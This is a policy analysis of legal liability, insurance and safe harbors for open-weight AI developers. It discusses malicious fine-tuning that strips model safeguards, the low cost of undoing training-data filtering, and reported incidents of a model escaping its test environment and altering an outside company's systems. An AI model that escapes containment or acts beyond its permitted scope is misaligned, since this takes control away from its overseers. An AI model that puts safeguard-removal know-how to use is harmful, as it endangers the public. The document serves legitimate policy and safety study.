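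Following NIST's framework should count as evidence of reasonable care, but is a weak basis for a complete defense. A legislature that wanted to offer a complete defense could also require the model to achieve a specified test result without its safeguards. The developer would then face the difficulties of certification, including a possible lack of good enough tests.

### What courts and attorneys general have done

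Fryc argues that courts are already using standards like NIST's AI framework to define reasonable care, even where no statute requires it. The principle that a recognized standard can be evidence of reasonable care is well established, but there is little evidence that courts have applied it to this framework. Fryc's two main negligence examples are a 2000 case against a South Carolina school district and a 2012 case against a cruise line. Both were decided long before NIST published the framework in 2023, so they show only that a judge could admit it as evidence.

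Under strict liability, the lab might not be able to show the jury that it had followed the framework. Most states allow evidence of industry standards in such cases, according to Fryc, but a minority do not. A developer that publishes weights nationally could therefore follow the same standard everywhere but be barred from presenting that evidence in some states.

Following a standard can also affect punitive damages, which courts award to punish especially bad conduct. Fryc notes that courts have generally, but not always, looked favorably on companies that followed industry standards. In a 2008 Tennessee case against DaimlerChrysler, compliance did not protect the company, which knew about a remaining risk and failed to warn people or fix it. An open-weight lab could be in a similar position if it followed NIST's framework, learned that its safeguards were easy to remove, and left this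 out of its model card.

Fryc's survey cites no decision applying the defenses in Colorado's or Texas's AI laws. Colorado's attorney general never enforced the 2024 act, and Texas's could not sue under HB 149 until early March 2026 because of the law's 60-day notice period. In Texas, a company that fixes the violation in time and documents how can't be sued for it, so many disputes may end without a judge deciding what the NIST clause means. A company that believes it did nothing wrong can ask for an expedited hearing, but only after the attorney general has sued.

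## Damage caps, insurance and compensation funds

Certificates, standards and safety documents affect a claimant's chance of winning, while a damage cap limits only what the developer pays. Suppose a legislature capped the lab's liability in the clinics' $40 million lawsuit at $10 million. If the lab had a 30% chance of being held liable, its expected cost would fall from $12 million to $3 million. If the clinics won, $30 million of their loss would go unpaid unless a fund covered it.

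How much the clinics lose from the cap depends on what the lab owns. If the legislature also required the lab to buy $10 million of insurance, the clinics could collect that much even if the lab had almost no assets.

| Lab's assets | Clinics collect with no cap and no insurance | Clinics collect with a $10 million cap and required insurance |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $2 million | $10 million |
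| $5 million | $5 million | $10 million |
| $100 million | $40 million | $10 million |

A cap also gives a rich lab less reason to be careful. Suppose a $2 million precaution would cut the chance of liability from 30% to 20%. Without a cap, the precaution would save the lab an expected $4 million in damages. With the cap, it would save only $1 million, so the lab would skip it.

### Nuclear plants

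The best-known American cap protects nuclear power companies. Utilities largely refused to build plants in the 1950s without affordable insurance, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), and Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Under the act, plant owners bear all liability to the public for a nuclear accident, and after a severe release of radiation they must also waive most of their legal defenses.

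The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes how nuclear plant owners fund compensation for accidents. Each plant site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. These payments are called retrospective premiums because nobody owes them until an accident happens. In a $3 billion accident, for example, the site's insurer would pay $500 million and the owners would pay about $26 million per reactor. The act limits the owners' payments to $24.7 million per reactor per year, so they would need more than a year to pay in full.

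With a 5% surcharge, the two layers can pay about $16.3 billion for one accident. Above that, Congress would decide whether to provide more, and the act doesn't specify where the money would come from.

The system has never faced a very large claim. The most expensive accident so far, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost the insurers about $71 million, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. They quickly advanced living expenses to families who had evacuated. Insurance is fairly cheap, averaging about $1.1 million a year for a site with one reactor.

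Critics call the cap a subsidy because owners don't pay the full cost of the worst accidents they could cause. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, has cost the public more than $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that a similar accident in the United States would have a liability limit of $47.8 billion, so victims would depend on Congress to cover nearly half of their losses.

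### Vaccines

The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 sends most claims to a government fund, whereas Price-Anderson pays victims through the companies' own liability. KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026) reports that lawsuits had by then driven some vaccine manufacturers out of the market and led others to raise their prices. A tax on every dose of the covered vaccines pays for the fund. The tax raised $131 million in fiscal year 2025, and the fund held $4.66 billion at the end of that year.

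An injured person has to petition the fund before suing, but doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. A table lists injuries for each vaccine and how soon the symptoms must appear. If a petitioner's injury matches the table, officials usually presume that the vaccine caused it. For any other injury, the petitioner has to prove causation. A petitioner who has no award after all appeals may be able to sue, with some limitations.

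HRSA, the federal agency that administers the program, reports in *Data & Statistics* (2026) that by August 2026 the program had decided 26,670 petitions, found about half of them compensable, and paid about $5.6 billion in total. A decision takes two to three years on average, which is slow for a program that Congress meant to be quicker than the courts.

A no-fault fund for AI would need much more money than one that only topped up awards from successful lawsuits. The clinics' negligence claim has an expected value of $12 million, but a fund that paid without proof of negligence would owe them the full $40 million. The fund would also need its own version of the injury table. "Overdose after following an app's advice" might work as an entry, but an entry for malware is hard to write because a human could have written the same code. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) expects disputes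 over what counts as an AI incident.

### Anti-terrorism technology

Under the *Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act of 2002*, or SAFETY Act, a company can ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to approve a technology designed to prevent terrorism or limit its harm. The company must then buy as much liability insurance as the Secretary requires. If terrorists attack and the technology fails, the company owes no more than that insurance covers, and courts can't award punitive damages. A company whose technology passes a more thorough review can also get a presumption that defeats lawsuits entirely, unless the company committed fraud or willful misconduct in its application.

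The lab couldn't use this act against the clinics, because it didn't design its model to fight terrorism. But if it published an open-weight model that screens orders for dangerous DNA, giving the model away wouldn't disqualify the lab, because the act covers anyone who "sells or otherwise provides" a technology.

Some of the other conditions would be awkward for open-weight models. One criterion is whether the technology would probably go unused without legal protection. That is hard to claim after publishing the weights, so a lab would do better to apply before release. The act also requires providers to sign mutual waivers of claims with their customers. A lab could put a waiver in its license, but it is unclear whether that would satisfy the Secretary when the lab doesn't know who its customers are. Finally, the Secretary can't require so much insurance that it would "unreasonably distort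 the sales price," a limit that is hard to apply to a free model.

### Proposals for AI

Most American proposals start from the nuclear scheme. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes making developers of frontier models strictly liable for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Liability would be exclusive, so victims could sue only the developer. In return, the law would cap the developer's liability, though it would also require the developer to carry insurance.

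Trout defends the cap by arguing that bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay, so a cap set well above a developer's assets, together with required insurance, would get victims more than they would collect today. Trout also argues that raising the cap far above about $200 billion would mostly discourage developers from building models, without making them more careful.

This would have both advantages and drawbacks for an open-weight developer. Suppose the attack on the clinics counted as an event that could easily have been catastrophic. Under strict liability, the clinics might have a 60% chance of winning, as in the certification example. A $10 million cap would then leave the lab with an expected cost of $6 million, half of what it faces under negligence with no cap. A $20 million cap would raise the expected cost to $12 million, the same as under negligence. With a cap near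 $200 billion, the lab would face the full $24 million and also have to buy insurance. Exclusive liability would also make the lab liable for harm caused by companies that had modified its model, as if a nuclear plant owner were liable for reactors that strangers had rebuilt.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, outline a system with several layers. Frontier developers would own a nonprofit insurer, called a mutual, that covered them all against catastrophes. Other companies in the industry could share whatever liability would bankrupt the one responsible, and the government would cover the largest losses. (Trout now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a specialist AI insurer, so the proposal would presumably be good for business.)

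*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that Congress prepare a similar federal backstop but introduce it in stages. It also recommends a qualification system modeled on the SAFETY Act. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* also uses Price-Anderson as its model.

European lawmakers have debated compulsory insurance for AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and (Compulsory) Insurance*, Faure and Li (2022) argue that liability insurance shouldn't be victims' only source of compensation, and describe obstacles to supplying it. European nuclear law already combines several sources. Under the Paris Convention, private insurance provides at least €700 million, the national government at least €500 million and a group of governments at least €300 million, according to *Unbounded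 Harms, Bounded Law*.

Developers could also raise money from investors by issuing catastrophe bonds, as AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes. If a lab issued $30 million of these bonds at 10% interest, it would pay investors $3 million a year, and a separate legal entity would hold their principal. If a defined catastrophe occurred, that money would go to victims. A company with customers might be able to afford the interest, but a university that gives its model away probably couldn't. Trout and colleagues add that someone would still have to assess the risk before investors could price the bonds sensibly.

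### Paying for disasters nobody could insure

Some disasters would be too large for any insurer or developer to pay for. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who criticized SB 3444, has proposed using punitive damages in smaller cases to make developers pay for the risk of such disasters.

Suppose releasing a model carries a one in 100,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $10 million. Suppose it also has a one in ten chance of causing an accident like the clinics', and that the clinics would certainly win their lawsuit. To make the developer bear the $10 million expected loss, a court would have to add $100 million in punitive damages to the clinics' award, because only one release in ten would lead to such a case.

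A plan to deter AI developers with the threat of punitive damages would fail if a $10 million cap applied to those damages. Even without a cap, a small open-weight lab couldn't pay a $100 million award, so it might ignore the threat.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects that this would be an unprecedented use of punitive damages and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Trout adds that juries would have to guess the size of the risk, and that developers might decide good lawyers were a better investment than safety. These objections seem strong, particularly the one about juries. Experts disagree widely about the chance of a disaster, and a jury would have to estimate it just after an accident had made it seem more likely.

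Trout would instead require developers to pay the government a risk-based fee before any training run above a compute threshold. In the example, the fee would be $10 million per model, whether or not the model ever hurt anyone. The threshold would be measured in "effective compute," the number of operations adjusted for better training methods, which would reduce the drift that affects fixed thresholds.

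The government would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including the developers themselves. To encourage honesty, it would reward answers that were more common than the respondents had predicted. The government could exclude a developer's own answer when setting that developer's fee. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

### Whether insurers would make developers safer

Besides paying claims, insurance can help prevent accidents, because insurers have their own reasons to avoid them. Nuclear insurers send engineers to inspect plants. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds that these insurers put considerable effort into pricing each site by its risk, although their policy limits protect them from the largest losses.

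Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, argue that insurers are unlikely to model AI risks accurately or get developers to reduce them. A reply also published by the institute argues the opposite, and Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers could use test results until they have a record of past claims.

Insurers are mostly withdrawing from AI coverage for now. CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed in 2026 to exclude AI from upcoming policies, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. Specialist AI policies exist, but they pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. Even OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million of coverage. A $10 million insurance requirement might therefore be realistic for some developers, but a $1 billion requirement would not be.

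Open weights make some of an insurer's work easier. An insurer could hire its own testers to attack the model before release, without asking for special access, and refuse to cover a model that was good at writing malware once its safeguards were removed. That refusal would be quite powerful if the law required insurance.

The insurer would lose most of its influence after the model's release. Trout and colleagues want insurers to work with model providers to track how policyholders use AI, but an open-weight developer can't track this. Canceling the developer's policy also wouldn't recall any copies of the model.

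The policy would also have to last as long as the risk. Suppose the lab bought a one-year policy in 2027, published its weights and closed in 2028. If a criminal used a copy against the clinics in 2030, they might have no lab or insurer to pay them. A legislature could require the lab to buy several years of coverage before release. With a 2% yearly chance of a lawsuit like the clinics' and a 30% chance of losing it, the expected cost of a $10 million policy is $60,000 a year, or $300,000 over five years, before the insurer's expenses and profit. A funded startup could afford that, but many volunteers couldn't.

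### Financing a fund for free models

The vaccine fund works because manufacturers sell doses and report how many they distribute. Congress can tax each dose, and officials can compare claims with the number of doses distributed. From 2006 to 2024, for example, the program compensated about two people per million doses.

A free model has no sale to tax, so a legislature could tax downloads instead. A tax of one cent per download would have raised $10 million from the billion downloads of Meta's Llama models. But downloads measure risk poorly. A hospital company might download a model once and use it on a million patients, while a hobbyist might download ten models and never open them. The tax would also miss copies that people pass to each other directly.

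No one can count the copies of an open-weight model already in use. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that the complicated supply chain also makes it harder to study the risks and to find good places to intervene. A compensation fund's managers would therefore struggle to predict claims or to charge each developer for the harm its models cause. They would also struggle to trace harm to a particular model because, as *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains, criminals can disable watermarks.

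A shared fund solves part of that last problem. The clinics could get paid without identifying the model if they could show that AI caused their loss. But a developer that pays the same whether or not its model caused the loss has little reason to spend more on safety. *Acting with AI* (2026) warns that insurance has this weakness unless liability also depends on what the responsible party did.

Trout's fee on training runs could be collected without any sales, because a developer has to pay for computing even if it gives the model away. Anyone whose fine-tuning falls below the threshold wouldn't pay the fee, including someone who removes a lab's safeguards. Foreign developers wouldn't pay it either, unless the government found a way to charge them. A nonprofit might have a grant for computing but not for a $10 million fee, so the government would have to decide whether to waive it.

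### Who could pay instead

Large AI developers have the most money and could share losses as nuclear plant owners do. If ten of them split the clinics' unpaid $30 million, each would owe $3 million. They might reasonably object to paying for accidents caused by free models that compete with their own. Nuclear companies accept a similar arrangement, but they all hold licenses and inspect one another's plants. An AI mutual could expel a careless member, but it would have no power over a volunteer who never joined. Three companies supply the models for more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so a levy based on use would fall mainly on them and give them a financial reason to lobby against open releases.

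*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), from the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, summarizes a model bill that would make a frontier developer strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm from its open model, or from modified versions, for five years after release. Universities, deployers and infrastructure providers would be exempt. The clinics' $40 million loss would probably be too small to qualify, unless it significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. For larger disasters, the bill would give Meta a strong reason to test its models, but it wouldn't help victims of a startup that had already spent its money.

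Hosting and cloud companies are easier to find than the people who use a model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that hosts, companies that adapt models and deployers all need their own governance. A site that hosts weights could charge large commercial users, and a cloud company could add a small levy to its computing bills. The cloud levy seems more promising because it would rise with use. But a cloud company may not know what its customers are running, so the levy would be hard to confine to open models, and criminals who used their own computers would not pay it.

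Commercial deployers are the closest equivalent to vaccine manufacturers. The startup behind the medication app has customers, so a legislature could tax its subscriptions and use the money to compensate patients. The model would stay free, and the charge would fall on a company that profits from it. However, Arnold points out that smaller companies near the end of the supply chain are often less able to prevent harm than the developer is. A levy on deployers would also suit the clinics' case poorly, because their attacker had no subscribers to tax and honest medical companies would have to pay for the damage done by malware.

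The state is the remaining option, and it is the best one to pay for such attacks if open models benefit the public as widely as their supporters believe. Price-Anderson sets a precedent with small reactors. A reactor below 100 megawatts stays out of the shared pool and buys a smaller insurance policy, and the federal government pays for damage above that policy, up to a total of $560 million. A legislature could similarly require a small open-weight lab to buy $1 million of insurance and have the state pay the clinics' other $39 million. It would need to require testing before release, or taxpayers would be covering labs that had taken no care.

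Victims would also need a fund with reliable money and fair procedures. The federal program that accompanies the PREP Act's immunity, for people injured by emergency medical products, depends on yearly appropriations rather than a dedicated tax. Its staff decide claims without hearings, and claimants can't appeal to a court. KFF reports that by March 2026 the program had found only 135 of 7,423 decided claims eligible for compensation. Most of the claims concerned COVID-19 vaccines, and the low approval rate doesn't prove that officials wrongly rejected claims. But if a fund for people harmed by AI worked the same way, they would have good reason to prefer a lawsuit.

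## Whether conditions met at release cover models altered afterwards

A court applying a safe harbor has to know which version of the model the protection covers. A developer qualifies by testing or documenting the version it releases. With open weights, a different version may cause the harm, because users can remove the model's safeguards and train it to do better at tasks it previously did badly.

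Some of these changes are accidental. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites research in which training a model on ordinary, harmless data weakened its safeguards. The startup behind the medication app could therefore make its model more likely to give dangerous advice while only trying to teach it about drugs. Criminals don't need the skill to alter a model themselves, because once one capable team has published a version without safeguards, anyone can download it.

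### Whether testing an open model is pointless

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026), an August article in Tech Policy Press, rejects the argument that testing open models before release is pointless. People who make this argument reason that if anyone can remove a model's safeguards, testing those safeguards reveals little about the model a criminal will use.

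In MacCarthy's example of the danger, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model without guardrails how to make a dangerous virus and start a pandemic. The model answered, though MacCarthy does not report whether the answer would have worked. A test of how often the original model refused such requests would not have predicted that this version would answer.

MacCarthy was objecting to the Trump administration's voluntary program for reviewing AI models, which apparently leaves out open-weight ones. (An open-weight developer could not use SB 3444's federal-evaluation route to immunity if the agency declined to review open models.)

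MacCarthy replies in part that people can also strip the safety features from closed models, so the possibility of removal is no reason to leave them out. This is true but not very persuasive, because the developer of a closed model can notice the abuse and cut off the customer.

A better reply is that models can cause trouble without anyone altering them. MacCarthy cites cybersecurity researchers who say that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, escaped its test environment. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 changed an outside company's systems during a security test. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, and that would be a strange reason to test it less rigorously.

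MacCarthy also wants the government to ban models that fail their assessments, and to enforce the ban through the sites that host weights and the cloud companies that run them. Such a ban would not stop people who already had a copy from running it on their own computers, which is a reason to finish the assessment before release.

Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* similarly argues that removable guardrails do not excuse developers from testing, because they need to learn that a model has become dangerous while they can still keep the weights private. People discovered only after the release of the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 that it could generate child sexual abuse material, and withdrawing it later did not remove it from circulation.

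A lab can find out before release what an altered copy of its model could do by testing the model's capabilities with its safeguards removed. Suppose the model refuses all 20 malware tasks with its safeguards in place but completes 12 of them without those safeguards. The 12 completed tasks show what an attacker could do with an altered copy. The refusals show only how the unaltered model responds, so the claim that testing is pointless is correct for tests of refusals but not for tests of capability.

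### How OpenAI tested an altered model

Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as it could. Developers of open-weight models had previously reported mainly how often the released version refused unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes the study, in which OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI made one version that almost never refused, then trained others to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

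They compared the results with those of OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version beat the human experts' baseline of 20%. It still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. The altered version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. On outside tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model.

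In cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 practice hacking challenges. Its score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. No model they tested could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered versions did not reach the High level in either field. The company then published the weights.

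### How much the study can support

Under a safe harbor, someone would need to check a study like this. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. OpenAI had asked only for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry but did not share them, and a court could not apply a safe harbor if only the defendant knew the threshold.

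The study also left out some attackers. METR gives the example of a biology startup that extensively retrains the model for its own purposes and then publishes the result for others to build on. OpenAI did not ask METR to consider whether gpt-oss would be dangerous in that case.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve, because they used fairly small training sets and simple tools. They also compared their altered version of gpt-oss with rival open models that had not been altered in the same way, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it probably was.

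OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss partly because, in that comparison, it added little to what other open models could already do. A legislature should be wary of making such a finding a condition for relief. If the test allowed each release to be 3% more capable than the last, ten releases could raise capability by 34%. The researchers themselves warn that a series of small increases could reach a dangerous level.

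The cybersecurity results also became outdated quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers. The limits of gpt-oss in 2025 would not show that an open-weight model with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's was safe.

### Other developers and the lack of a standard test

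In March 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* identified no frontier open-weight model other than OpenAI's whose developer had reported testing maliciously fine-tuned versions before release.

Thinking Machines also tested altered versions of its models Inkling and Inkling-Small that summer, before publishing them. According to its post *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company trained versions to comply with harmful requests and found that they gave no help with weapons or cyberattacks beyond what existing open models offered. Four outside organizations also tested Inkling. The post gives no scores, so readers can't tell how close the models came to a worrying result. Training a model to comply is also a milder alteration than training it to be good at harmful tasks, and OpenAI did both.

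Researchers increasingly agree that developers should test altered versions of their models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats malicious fine-tuning as a necessary part of any worst-case assessment of an open-weight model. But researchers have not settled on a method. Earlier studies used different attacks, assumptions and measures, according to *TamperBench* (2026), which introduces the first benchmark for resistance to tampering and compares 21 open-weight models under nine attacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still lists the real-world effectiveness of safeguards for open-weight models as a key gap in the evidence.

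A legislature could adopt parts of this without waiting for a standard test. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends repeating the affected tests whenever a developer materially changes a model's training, its tools or how it is released. Under such a rule, a company that had tested a model for use on its own servers would have to test it again before publishing the weights.

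Developers could also watch people alter a model before releasing its weights. Thinking Machines suggests a stage in which customers fine-tune the model on the company's servers, where the company can monitor them and revoke their access. Z.AI, the Chinese company that helped write the framework, released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026. It let vetted security partners test the model first, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A stage like this would probably reveal more about problems customers cause by accident than about what criminals plan to do, since criminals could wait for the weights.

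### Safeguards that are harder to remove

The difference between the tested model and the altered one would matter less if safeguards survived fine-tuning. The most promising approach is to keep hazardous material out of the training data, so that a user who removes the model's refusals can get less hazardous information from it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For some models, they filtered out documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training, and filtering used less than 1% of the total computing. The filtered models performed no worse on unrelated tasks. They withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens of text related to the filtered material, more than ten times as much as models with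 safeguards added after training could withstand.

But a filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone gave it, for example through a search tool. Its weights would then be the same ones the developer had tested.

Research in 2026 has mostly confirmed that filtering training data works better than the alternatives. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compared filtering with a leading method for making a trained model unlearn knowledge. Filtering was up to ten times harder to undo in models with 1.8 billion parameters, and its advantage grew with model size.

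In absolute terms, however, undoing the filtering is cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would take about ten hours on a high-end chip, or $50 at $5 an hour. They also trained protein models with up to 3 billion parameters on data that excluded viral proteins. The filtering worsened the models' performance on viral proteins without harming it elsewhere, but further training restored the lost performance for at most about $80 in the largest model and less in smaller ones. An attacker would also need suitable data and some expertise, which may be harder to get than the money.

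*DETER* (2026) tested training that actively suppresses unwanted knowledge, added to filtering, with medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In the largest model, filtering alone failed after further training on 0.10 million tokens, while filtering with suppression failed after 2.09 million, about 21 times as many but still only 0.010% of the tokens used in the original training. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the apparent advantage of filtered models can vanish altogether, so removing information does not by itself guarantee that a model will be slow to relearn it.

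No developer can now guarantee that its safeguards would survive a determined attacker, so a harbor that required this would protect nobody. A harbor could instead require developers to filter dangerous material out of their training data. A lab that spent $5 million on computing for training would spend less than $50,000 of that on a filter like the one in *Deep Ignorance*. If the filter removed a one in a thousand chance of a $100 million loss, it would avoid an expected loss of $100,000. A lab that skipped it would then be negligent under the P × L > B test, because the expected loss (P × L) would exceed the burden of preventing it (B).

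The statute would have to specify how good the filter must be. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biological material in gpt-oss's training data, and the model performed about as well on biology as expected without the filtering. Filtering would also help the clinics less than it would help victims of a biological weapon. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists as an open question whether filtering can separate harmful abilities from closely related useful ones, such as attacking computer networks from defending them.

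### Four rules for the same attack

Suppose a safe harbor bars negligence claims against developers who meet its conditions, and the lab meets them. A freelance programmer then removes the model's refusals, trains it further on malware and publishes the result. A criminal with no money uses this version to cause the clinics' $40 million loss.

This time the clinics identify the programmer, who has $100,000 and would certainly lose a lawsuit. Without the safe harbor, the clinics would have a 30% chance of winning against the lab, which can pay in full. The legislature could have written any of four rules about altered models.

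| Rule | What the clinics can expect from the lab | What they can collect from the programmer |
|---|---|---|
| Test only the released version | $0 | $100,000 |
| Test a deliberately altered version | $0 if that version passed; $12 million if it failed and the lab published anyway | $100,000 |
| End the harbor after a substantial modification | $12 million if the change counts as substantial; otherwise $0 | $100,000 |
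| Pass responsibility to the modifier | $0 | $100,000 |

### Testing only the released version

The lab's model refused all 20 malware tasks, so it passed. The clinics collect $100,000 and bear the other $39.9 million themselves.

This rule costs developers the least and is the easiest for a judge to apply. It would be reasonable for a closed model, because people normally use the version that was tested. For an open model, it gives the lab immunity based on a test that the programmer's changes have made irrelevant, and the lab has no legal reason to find out about the 12 tasks.

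### Testing a deliberately altered version

Suppose instead that the harbor requires the lab to remove the safeguards itself, train the model further on malware, and show that the altered model completes no more than 5 of the 20 tasks. The lab's model completes 12, so the lab does not qualify. It can keep the weights private, which leaves the programmer with nothing to alter, or publish them and face the clinics' lawsuits without immunity.

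If the altered model completes only four tasks, the lab gets its immunity. The programmer may still get more out of the model than the testers did, and the clinics would then be left with $100,000. The rule protects people mainly by preventing attacks, and it does nothing extra for victims of the attacks it fails to prevent.

The statute would have to specify how hard testers should try. If every lab had to imitate OpenAI's attacker, with a computing budget in the millions, few small labs could qualify. A legislature might require small labs to test only the cheap changes that thousands of people could make. Those tests would cover the programmer but not METR's biology startup. CTC at West Point, a counterterrorism research center, proposes testing before an open release how well safeguards resist removal. This would be cheaper, but it would measure how quickly the refusals disappear, not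 what the model can do without them.

### Ending the harbor after a substantial modification

Under this rule, the lab loses its immunity if the programmer's change was substantial, and the clinics' claim against it is worth $12 million again. If the lab had only $5 million, the claim would be worth $1.5 million.

Whether the harbor still applies depends on which changes the law treats as significant. Under a threshold based on computing power, like the one for fine-tuning in SB 1047, the programmer's work would count as trivial and the lab would remain immune. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* explains that under the European Union's rules for general-purpose models, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider if the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A legislature could borrow this test to decide when a harbor ends. Removing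 a model's refusals might meet the test by raising the risk, even if it added no new knowledge.

Even that definition could miss some cases, because the criminal could have given the lab's original model a search tool and a folder of documents about malware without modifying the weights.

Developers would object that they could lose their protection because of something a stranger did without their knowledge. The harbor would also be worth much less for open models than for closed ones, since altered versions are a large part of an open-weight developer's liability risk. The objection is fair, but losing the harbor would not automatically make the lab liable. The clinics would still have to prove that publishing the weights was careless. A lab that had tested an altered version and found little danger would have good evidence that publishing was not careless.

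### Passing responsibility to the modifier

The last rule treats the programmer as the developer of the altered model and releases the lab from liability. It works well when the modifier can afford to pay damages. If a security company with $50 million had done the retraining, the clinics could have collected their full $40 million, and the company would have had a strong reason to test its version before publishing it. The company would also have known more than the lab about the changes.

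Because the programmer was identified, the clinics get $100,000, the same amount they would get if the law had not required any test of altered versions. They would get nothing if the programmer had remained anonymous.

It may also be hard to decide who the modifier is. One person might remove a model's refusals, another might train it on malware, and a third might combine it with something else. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that such long supply chains make it hard to determine who is accountable. Researchers can sometimes trace an altered model to the original, but people can defeat their methods with some effort.

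The European rule passes on regulatory duties but does not decide who pays damages. According to the framework, it remains unsettled who should answer for a harmful modification. A legislature could make the programmer liable and still leave the lab open to a negligence suit. The clinics would then have the programmer's $100,000 and a $12 million claim against the lab.

Companies that run models for other people might also be able to pay damages. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point wants obligations to cover these companies as well as developers. If the criminal had used the altered model through one of them, the clinics might have been able to sue that company too, but not if the criminal had run the model at home.

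### Combining the rules

The strongest condition for an open-weight harbor would require the lab to test an altered version of its model, and would limit protection to the kinds of alteration tested. If the lab tested what someone could do with $10,000 of further training, the harbor would apply if a programmer spent $2,000 but not if the programmer spent $500,000. In the second case, ordinary negligence law would apply, and the lab could argue that hardly anyone would have spent that much.

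Tying the breadth of protection to the breadth of testing would give labs a reason to test thoroughly. The clinics would need to show how much the programmer had spent, which they might learn from the programmer's records if they could find the programmer.

It would still leave them with $100,000 whenever the harbor applied. The legislature could give them more by replacing the immunity with a $10 million damage cap and compulsory insurance, which would make their claim against the lab worth $3 million.

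## Federal bills that would limit or expand developers' liability

The clinics are suing the lab under state negligence law. Congress could block that claim by passing a federal law that overrides state law, which is called preemption. It could also give injured people new claims against developers. Since 2025, members of Congress, the White House and AI companies have made proposals of both kinds. None had become law by early December 2026.

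### How preemption can work as a safe harbor

Suppose Congress barred states from imposing any requirement on AI models, and courts decided that this covered negligence claims. Unless the federal law created a claim the clinics could bring, they would have no basis for a suit, and the lab's expected liability would fall from $12 million to zero. Even the disclosure bills would require a lab to publish something before it got immunity, but this law would give a lab that had never tested its model the same protection as one that had spent $2 million on testing.

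Something similar has happened with medical devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued after a catheter burst during a heart procedure. Federal law prohibited states from adding their own "requirements" for such devices. The Supreme Court held that the duty of care in negligence law was one of these requirements, so the claim failed. (Medtronic had at least put the catheter through a rigorous federal review before selling it.)

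A few words in a statute can decide whether injured people keep their claims. In 2002, the Supreme Court held that a federal statute displacing state boating laws and regulations did not bar a negligence suit over a death from a boat propeller.

### Ball's savings clause

Congress can remove most of this doubt with a savings clause, a provision stating which existing laws or claims a new statute leaves in force. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a model statute by former White House AI adviser Ball (2025), contains one. It keeps tort claims over misuse, on the theory that tort law suits a fast-changing technology better than detailed regulation does. Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* would instead shield certified developers from those claims.

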